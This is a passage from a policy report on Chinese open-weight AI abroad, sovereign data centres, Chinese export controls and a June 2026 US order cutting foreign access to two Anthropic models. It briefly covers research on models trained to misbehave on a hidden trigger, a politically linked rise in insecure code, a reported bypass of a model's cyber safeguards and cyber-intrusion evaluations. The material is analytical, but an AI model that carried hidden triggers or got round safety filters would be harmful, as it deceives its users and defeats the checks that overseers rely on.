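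Kenya's agreement for Konza, a new town outside Nairobi, is typical of these loans. In 2019 Kenya signed a contract worth about $170 million with Huawei for a data centre and city-management systems, and China provided a low-interest loan to pay for it. China's Export-Import Bank normally requires borrowers to spend at least half of such a loan on Chinese goods and services. The borrower gets equipment it could not otherwise afford, but it has much less freedom to choose the supplier and must repay the loan even if the equipment works poorly.

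### How widely other countries use Chinese AI

Each measure of Chinese AI use abroad covers only part of it. Hugging Face counts model downloads. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, publishes how much text each model processes. Microsoft has estimated DeepSeek's market share by country, and the market research firm Synergy tracks cloud spending.

| Measure | Result | What it fails to count |
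|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, 2025 | Chinese models 41%, American models 31% | whether anyone used the model, and in which country |
| Models adapted from Qwen and shared on Hugging Face, March 2026 | over 100,000, the most for any model family | how many people use each one, and adaptations that companies keep private |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, year to November 2025 | Chinese open-weight models about 13% on average, nearly 30% in some weeks | models on private machines, and customers who buy directly from a developer |
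| DeepSeek's market share, 2025 (Microsoft) | 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, over 10% in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe | all other Chinese models, and copies running under another name |
| Spending on cloud infrastructure, mid-2025 (Synergy) | Alibaba about 4%; Amazon, Microsoft and Google 63% together | how much of the spending is for AI, and how much of Alibaba's share is outside China |

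Download counts probably exaggerate Chinese influence, because an automated system may download the same file thousands of times and many of the most popular files are small models that people use for experiments. OpenRouter's figures are better evidence of real use, but its customers are developers who shop around, so they are more likely than a bank or a ministry to try a cheap new model.

Microsoft's estimates are the most useful for comparing regions. DeepSeek did best in countries where American companies do not offer their chatbots, such as Russia, Belarus and Cuba. In Africa, price probably matters more, since DeepSeek's chatbot is free. Its share was low in North America and Europe. But the estimates leave out European companies that run Qwen on their own servers, and companies like these may be the most important users of open-weight models. Stanford HAI sensibly urges governments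 to find out how people use the models before making policy about them, though this is hard to do.

Chinese models have spread to many countries that Chinese computing power has not reached, and most of those countries run the models on American chips.

### How close Kimi K3 came to the frontier

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that it scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable models. Moonshot first offered it as an online service and then published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

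Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and published the results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one exercise, a model has to break into a simulated company network in 32 successive steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in this field. On a separate benchmark of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious type of result, which the best models achieved in about half of the tasks.

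In this field, Kimi K3 was about a third of the way from the previous best open model to the closed frontier, much further behind the frontier than its general benchmark scores suggest. The testers called their findings preliminary, and their overall rating of Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because it is based only on the 41-task benchmark. In the network exercise, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders.

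The gap may have narrowed since. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding, from September 2026, that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could match Mythos Preview at one difficult type of cyber task. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That lag is shorter than the seven-month average that Epoch AI estimates for Chinese models since 2023. The finding comes from a competitor of Zhipu and concerns one ability, so it doesn't show that open Chinese models have caught up overall.

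### American companies that use Chinese models

Even companies with easy access to the best American models use Chinese ones. In April 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began to investigate why. They obtained documents and briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The chairs published their findings on 20 November. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

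In their July letter to DoorDash, the chairs acknowledged that the companies had sensible reasons to use Chinese models, which can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more room for customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). They also found that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance. Williams (2026) similarly argues in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of prioritising frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

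The chairs are alarmed mainly because of what happened with Huawei. Small American telephone companies kept buying its equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product, and the customer may never learn where the model came from.

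Their other reasons are that Chinese developers can raise their prices or tighten their licences once customers depend on them, and that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary testing misses. They also say that much of the models' quality comes from distillation of American models, so an American company that adopts one is rewarding theft. When the chairs opened the investigation, they wrote that such companies "are importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*).

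The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A telephone network's operator depends on the manufacturer for spare parts and software updates for as long as the network runs, and replacing the equipment means sending crews to thousands of masts. A company that runs a model on its own server needs nothing from the developer, and the chairs themselves estimate that replacing a model would take months. Their argument about tracing is stronger. A government that cannot find out which products contain Qwen can't judge how exposed it is, and the chairs' proposal to list the AI components in each product would help, whatever else Congress decides.

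The chairs also warn of cyberattacks using open-weight models, and cite breaches at several large South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. This is a serious problem, but it has little to do with whether American companies adopt the models, because an attacker could still download the weights if Airbnb stopped using them. Just Security instead proposes that the government test all powerful models, American and Chinese, and allow only those that pass onto the market.

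The chairs made 12 recommendations, including an American programme to develop open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The executive branch had already, in October 2026, ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, an order that China's commerce ministry condemned as discriminatory, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

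### How a model that users can keep gives influence

A developer can't withhold weights that its users already have, so it can influence those users only through what they will need later or through what the weights contain.

Users will want newer models, and a company whose competitors have moved to something better will be at a disadvantage within a year or so. How much a user loses without the next Chinese release depends on how much better it is than the best substitute. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built versions of its model for South-East Asian languages on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and, in November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. It could presumably switch again. Each switch means repeating the adaptation work, but the programme keeps its own training data, which would be the hardest part to replace.

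Many users also need someone to run the model. At 4 bits per parameter, which is a heavily compressed form, Kimi K3's weights fill 1,400 gigabytes:

- 2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 18 of them to hold the model, and more to serve many people at once. Few schools or small companies can afford that. If they use Moonshot's own service, Moonshot has the same power over them as the provider of a closed model. But American cloud companies also host Chinese models. Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek's R1 within days of its release. A customer who uses DeepSeek through Microsoft depends on Microsoft for the service and the chips, and therefore on the American government. Chinese developers gain users this way but cannot put pressure on them.

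Technical support could create a stronger tie. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes Chinese researchers at a state academy who describe a strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". A government that adopts a Chinese model and buys a Huawei data centre, Huawei's software and support from engineers would find it much harder to switch suppliers than a company that has downloaded Qwen. The free model would then mainly attract customers for the paid products and services.

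A developer can also influence users through what its model tells them. Since August 2023 Chinese rules have required AI services for the public in China to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. The rules do not apply to services offered only abroad, but the developers publish much the same weights for everyone. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of a US government with an interest in the result, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Two months later the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of ordinary requests, but in 27% when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental result of the political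 training.

Users of an open-weight model can retrain it to counter its political slant. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 in February 2025 to answer questions that DeepSeek had trained it to avoid. It could do so because it knew what to look for. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave badly only when given a particular trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has done anything similar. Still, most users, unlike Perplexity, lack the staff to test a model and will take on its political slant without noticing.

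### Beijing's power over future releases

The Chinese government also has a say in whether a developer publishes its next model. In the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, which draws on a Reuters report, notes that the talks covered open-weight models as well as closed ones. The ministry faces a dilemma, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026), because cutting off foreign users could ruin the models' competitiveness abroad, but attackers could use a model as capable as Mythos against China if a Chinese company published its weights.

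The ministry's answer, on 16 October, was a draft list of export controls that includes 23 AI technologies. China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) invited comments until 15 November, and in the meantime required companies to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad. They have to tell the ministry who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. A ministry spokesperson set out how the controls would apply to models in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026):

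| How a foreign customer gets a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Over the internet, through an app, a website or a programming interface | outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the customer's own device | outside the controls |
| On the Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | export licence, which the ministry would grant automatically |
| As an open release | export licence, which the ministry would grant almost at once |
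| Installed on local machines abroad | export licence |

Weights that are already public are exempt. The draft also bans the export of some technologies outright, including AI that generates malicious software. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry said most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. DeepSeek and MiniMax soon completed their registration for open releases and foreign licensing, according to a state-linked account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

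The draft is much milder than the July talks suggested, but the AI exports it makes easiest are those that leave the customer most dependent. A foreign ministry can use a Chinese model over the internet without Beijing's permission, though the Chinese provider can cut it off at any time. The supplier needs a licence if the ministry wants to run a restricted model on its own servers, where nobody could cut it off. Biden's Diffusion Rule made a similar distinction for closed American models.

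The automatic licence for open releases places little burden on developers today, but it establishes that publishing weights is an export that requires permission, and the ministry could later stop granting that permission automatically. The ministry could also favour some countries over others. The spokesperson promised easier terms for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. Such terms can't apply to a model that anyone can download, so they would matter more if China began to publish fewer open models.

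There are no reports yet of China demanding that a government change its policy in return for a model. If Beijing stopped new releases, companies in Singapore or San Francisco could move to American or European models at some cost. Russia, Belarus and Cuba would have fewer choices, because the leading American companies don't serve them. China's models therefore give it the most influence over countries that the United States has already shut out.

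## Who controls a data centre built abroad

Many governments that rely on foreign AI insist on having at least the machines on their own soil. Data centres and other schemes to provide computing power made up 80% of government-backed AI projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months, according to CNAS (2026). A local site is subject to the host country's courts and inspectors, but a foreign company often runs the machines and must obey its own government as well as the host's.

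### Territory and nationality

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim authority. Under the territorial principle, a state governs what happens inside its borders, so Irish law applies to every data centre in Ireland. Under the nationality principle, it governs its own citizens and companies wherever they are, so American law also applies to Microsoft's data centres in Ireland. If the two laws conflict, the company has to break one of them. Under its export law, the United States also claims authority over chips even after a foreign company has bought them, as in the November 2026 rule on leasing to Chinese customers.

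The best-known American law of this kind, the CLOUD Act, came out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland. American investigators had a warrant for the emails in a drugs case, but Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress changed the law in March 2018 while the case was before the Supreme Court, which then ruled that there was nothing left to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. Cloud and communications companies under US jurisdiction must now produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

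The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) argues that the CLOUD Act gave investigators no new power. It says that to get the contents of an email account, they must still persuade an independent judge that there is probable cause that it holds evidence of a specific crime. It adds that Britain, France, Australia and many other countries also claim the right to data that companies within their reach store abroad. The paper describes criminal investigations fairly but leaves out intelligence work. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a warrant for each person.

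The CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand copies of data from providers under US jurisdiction, even when the data is stored abroad, but it gives nobody the power to switch off a data centre. Washington would use export controls or sanctions to do that.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which American officials cited against Huawei, requires citizens as well as organisations to help the intelligence agencies. Article 10, in the translation recorded by openparliament.ca, allows the agencies to work abroad as well as at home. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to give data to the security services on request, and forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. CNA, an American research organisation, warns that such laws are worded vaguely enough for officials to interpret them very broadly.

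Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argues that the Chinese system differs from the American one mainly in that no independent court can block a government demand and no public reporting would reveal it. He concedes that the public evidence does not settle whether Beijing wants its companies abroad to gather foreign data. A host country is exposed to both legal systems. It has a better chance of contesting an American demand, but only if it learns of the demand, and American intelligence orders are usually secret too.

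### How much of the world's capacity American companies run

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how far the nationality principle could extend. They used an AI search tool to look for data centres, supercomputers and computing clouds in 193 countries, then checked the results by hand. The search, which ended in the third quarter of 2024, found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only lent money or supplied hardware.

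Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the study used investment as a proxy for computing power. Investment across the projects totalled $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese, counting only sites outside China | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
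| Domestic, excluding Chinese companies in China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fairly few of the projects, but these include most of the expensive ones. The investment figures are only a rough guide to computing power, because construction costs differ between countries and a planned site counts as much as a finished one.

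Because the operators of some projects are unidentified, American companies' share of investment could be anywhere from 48%, if they run none of those projects, to 84%, if they run all of them. For AI projects, the range is 56% to 81%.

The Chinese figures are much less reliable. The 5% includes sites inside China, so the sample must have missed most of the capacity in the world's second-largest AI industry. The 1% for sites outside China may also be too low, because many projects have no published price.

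Adding these results to an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States, Richardson and colleagues calculate that American law could reach about 76% of the total:

- 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

This calculation applies the 48% to China as well, where American companies run very little capacity. If China has 10% of the world's capacity and American companies run none of it, the result falls to about 71%. It could rise again if some of the unidentified operators are American.

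Richardson and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026, but its data end before the Gulf agreements and most of the recent growth in AI data centres. Two newer sources support the general picture, but they measure slightly different things and so do not update the 48%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the dataset behind its estimate of the largest American companies' share, does not record where the chips are. An Oxford census of nine large American, Chinese and European cloud providers found AI chips across 132 of their cloud regions in 33 countries. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had both local sites and domestic companies to run them, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

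Counting only investment with a known American or Chinese operator, Richardson and colleagues also found 26 countries where all of it was American-operated and eight where all of it was Chinese-operated. Only five had both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. This apparent division into spheres could easily change, because many of these countries have only a few large projects and one new contract could move a country from one group to another.

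### One data centre, layer by layer

Suppose a national telephone company owns a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which would need about 20 megawatts. An American cloud company operates the data centre, and the country's health ministry uses it to run a closed American model. The times below are rough estimates.

| Layer | Who can stop it | How quickly | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|---|
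| Building and power | the host government, the owner or the grid company | within hours | keep it running, whatever the suppliers want |
| Cloud software | the operator, by choice or on Washington's orders | within minutes of deciding to | sue the operator, or have local engineers rebuild the system in weeks or months |
| Installed chips | nobody abroad, unless someone has added a remote switch | over years, as chips fail and age | store spare parts and save the chips for the most important work |
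| New chips | Nvidia, or the US Commerce Department by refusing a licence | at the next order | buy second-hand or slower chips |
| Closed model | the developer, by choice or on Washington's orders | minutes to days | move to another model, in days if it has prepared and months if it has not |

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could cause users to lose access to a closed model within days. The ministry in this example could run an open-weight model on the same chips instead, perhaps with worse results, but only if the cloud software still worked. That software includes a control plane, which checks who may log in, assigns work to machines and installs updates. If the operator withdraws the control plane, 10,000 working processors become unusable until someone installs a replacement.

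The layers that can fail fastest are the easiest to replace. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the ministry is highly sensitive to its operator and model developer, but if either failed, competent engineers could restore most of its work within months. The ministry is most vulnerable to chip licensing.

An operator can cut off a customer quickly. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. Indian courts had some leverage over Microsoft because it does a lot of business in India, but a smaller country's courts might have had less.

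The host can also choose a different kind of cloud. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, sort the "sovereign" clouds that American companies sell into three types:

- **The American company runs the cloud, with extra controls for the customer.** Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, which makes stored data unreadable to Microsoft. The keys do nothing to prevent a shutdown. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe in court, which amounts to admitting that they could receive one.
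- **A local company runs the American company's technology.** In France, S3NS, majority-owned by the defence company Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a venture of Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. This puts the data outside American control much more reliably, but the local company still needs software updates from the United States.
- **The cloud runs on disconnected machines.** Local staff with security clearance manage it, mostly for defence and intelligence agencies. It should keep working if the supplier withdraws, though it will gradually fall behind on updates.

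Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the first two types. Staff who live in the EU run it separately from Amazon's other systems, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so it gives weaker protection against American legal demands than S3NS or Bleu do. None of the three types protects the supply of new chips.

### Lock-in, upkeep and debt

Nvidia had led or supported AI data centre projects in 25 countries by June 2026, often with telephone companies as partners. It promotes local operation as a way to keep data away from foreign authorities. Local operation helps with that, but customers also become more dependent on Nvidia's software. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that moving to chips from AMD or Intel would require extensive rewriting of code. The amount of rewriting depends on the work. A popular open-weight model may already run on several makes of chip, whereas a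 research institute with years of its own Nvidia code would have to convert and test it all. Training developers increases the dependence further. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India alone, according to Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*.

The owner of a data centre's equipment may not be able to run it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (formal ownership and jurisdiction) from operational sovereignty (the ability to see what the system is doing, make decisions about it and carry them out). AI data centres are harder to run than ordinary ones. Air cooling stops being practical at around 20 to 30 kilowatts per cabinet, and a cabinet of 72 GB300s uses well over 100 kilowatts, so the centre needs liquid cooling and technicians who understand it. If those technicians all work for the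 American operator, the owner will struggle to take over.

Chip failures would reduce a data centre's capacity only slowly, even without spare parts. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Even if every interruption had meant a dead chip, Meta would have lost only about 6% of its chips a year. At that rate, a centre with no spare parts would still have nearly three quarters of its chips after five years. By then, new chips would be more than five times as fast as the old ones if they kept improving at the recent pace.

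Licences can delay a project before it opens, as when American export controls held up Nvidia chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Closed models and much of the software around them are sold by subscription, so the host loses access when the contract ends. Singh and Sengupta add that even a model that starts out under national control can become dependent on foreign companies through updates and links to outside services. The host therefore needs people who can test and retrain the model for as long as it is in use.

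A state loan for a data centre, like the Chinese one for Kenya's Konza, may run for 15 or 20 years, while the chips are out of date in about five. The borrower may need to replace them before it has paid for them, and will find it easiest to go back to the same lender and supplier. Private lenders can have a more direct claim on the equipment. Epoch AI notes that technology companies use some AI data centres as collateral, so a lender could take the machines after a default, regardless of the host government's plans for them.

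### The host's side of the bargain

The host government can also tax the centre, ration its electricity, order inspections, forbid the operator to obey foreign data requests, or seize the site. Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, argued in 1971 that power tends to shift to the host after a foreign company invests. The company can go elsewhere before construction, but once it has spent money on buildings it can't move, the host can demand better terms.

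Host governments also have plenty of influence before construction. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening one year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its value. Companies should therefore be willing to pay at least double the American price for electricity to open a year earlier. A government that can offer a quick permit and grid connection has something valuable to trade. Many governments now demand full operational control, and some want majority local ownership, according to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*. In Richardson and colleagues' sample, 12% of projects had reported setbacks, most often because of politics or regulation in the host country or a lack of resources such as money and energy.

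Seizing a site is a much weaker option than Vernon's argument suggests. Yew and colleagues compare AI with Middle Eastern oil, where producing countries gained formal ownership in the 1970s but risked having only "token authority" if they lacked the expertise to supervise the companies. Countries that built that expertise, such as Saudi Arabia, gained real control and became much richer. But a seized oil field can keep producing for decades, while seized chips soon become outdated. The host may not get a working system either, because the operator can lock its software and encrypted disks from abroad. The host could still run Nvidia chips with freely available software, but Google's own chips would be far harder to use without Google.

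The supplier's government can also retaliate elsewhere in the supply chain. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. In November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control. A country that seized an American data centre would similarly risk losing its supply of new chips.

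Local ownership also weakens the host's threat to seize the site. In the example above, the telephone company bought the building and the chips, so Nvidia has already been paid and the American operator has little to lose if relations break down. If the operator had spent its own billions on the site, it would have a strong reason to lobby Washington against a cut-off. The host can either own the machines and keep using them after a dispute, or let the supplier invest its own capital in the hope of preventing a dispute. Neither choice binds the American government, which decides on the licences and has no money invested in the site.

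## June 2026: the United States cuts off foreign access to two AI models

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreigners use its two most capable models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down worldwide that evening. One of them, Fable 5, became available to the public again on 1 July. The order applied to foreign customers wherever they and the machines were, so using a data centre in their own country did not protect them.

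### From the first letter to the last

President Trump had signed an executive order on testing powerful models ten days earlier, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments until 1 August to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary review. Under the review, developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials would help to choose. Trump specified that these provisions did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

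Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the review existed. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the general public, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders.

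Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. US export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered a company in Berlin, an Indian student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

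The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. It left its older models running. After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that his third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models.

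OpenAI released its own new model, GPT-5.6, in stages over the same weeks. The table shows which customers could use each model.

| Dates | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | the general public | a small number of Glasswing partners | not yet released |
| 12–26 June | nobody | nobody | not yet released |
| 26–30 June | nobody | more than 100 listed American institutions | a small group of partners known to the government |
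| 1–8 July | the general public | American organisations, with international partners still waiting on 30 June | the same small group |
| from 9 July | the general public | not clear from public statements | the general public |

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Officials gave their side mostly through the press and later testimony. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the weakness made a cyber weapon usable and described the export control as a last resort.

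Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026), but gave no details.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever get around, so the same standard would stop every new release in the industry. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

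It later tested the claim about other models. Several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If that is right, foreign attackers could still get from China anything the order denied them.

Anthropic had an interest in this result. Its tests covered only what the researchers had got out of Fable 5, so the tests could not rule out a more serious bypass. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept its users from the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic itself expected somebody to defeat those safeguards broadly one day. The government's worry was therefore reasonable, but the public evidence supports a quick repair much better than a worldwide withdrawal. Anthropic made the repair by training a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

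Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two rival explanations for the order. Some people thought Anthropic had angered the White House by giving a powerful version of the model to a South Korean telecoms company. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) also reports American concern about partners with links to China. Others thought the order continued Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

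The official explanation best fits how the cutoff ended, since Fable 5 came back once Anthropic changed its safeguards. But worries about China would help explain why Lutnick cited a rule on foreign military intelligence and why American institutions got Mythos 5 back first. The Pentagon quarrel may have made officials less patient, but it doesn't explain why they also asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

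### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. Normally a company checks published export rules to find out whether its product needs a licence. With an is-informed letter, the Bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a rule. Kessler told Congress that such a letter also doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

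The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says this order is unprecedented in its breadth, though not in its method.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited:

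- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The export regulations let the Bureau require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The regulation on military intelligence is a strange basis for a ban that covered Canadians. The 2018 Act is broader, but it requires consulting other agencies and notifying the public. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had met those requirements. Kessler confirmed in testimony a month later that other agencies had conducted no review.

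The larger legal difficulty is that nothing obviously leaves the United States when a foreigner uses an American model. The user types a request and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The Bureau had long advised that neither using software remotely nor renting computing power was an export. Even the Diffusion Rule had left foreign customers free to use closed models over the internet.

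To cut off foreigners inside the United States, the department needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to them as an export to their home countries. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the Bureau decided in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology itself, and that potential access is not enough. Fable 5's users never see its weights, design or source code.

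The government had two plausible replies. One was that a user can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. If laborious reconstruction doesn't turn a program into controlled technology, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a model.

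Rozenshtein raises a better argument for the government, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. Giving those instructions to a user would clearly count as releasing them. However, Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including their help with recipes and tax returns. To justify that, the department would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

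In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let the Bureau control remote use of restricted technology. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that legislators thought the Bureau lacked that power. But Congress also passes laws to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have, so the bill is only modest evidence for Mayer Brown's interpretation.

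Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick lifted the order a week later, before any court had settled the question, and the Bureau avoided the same question in its November rule on leased chips.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. It did so at the government's request but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

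Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a source described the outcome as a green light from the administration. A White House official denied this, citing the executive order of 2 June and saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right that the order creates no licensing system. But Trump's disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models, so the Commerce Department could still demand a licence under export law, as it had done with Anthropic.

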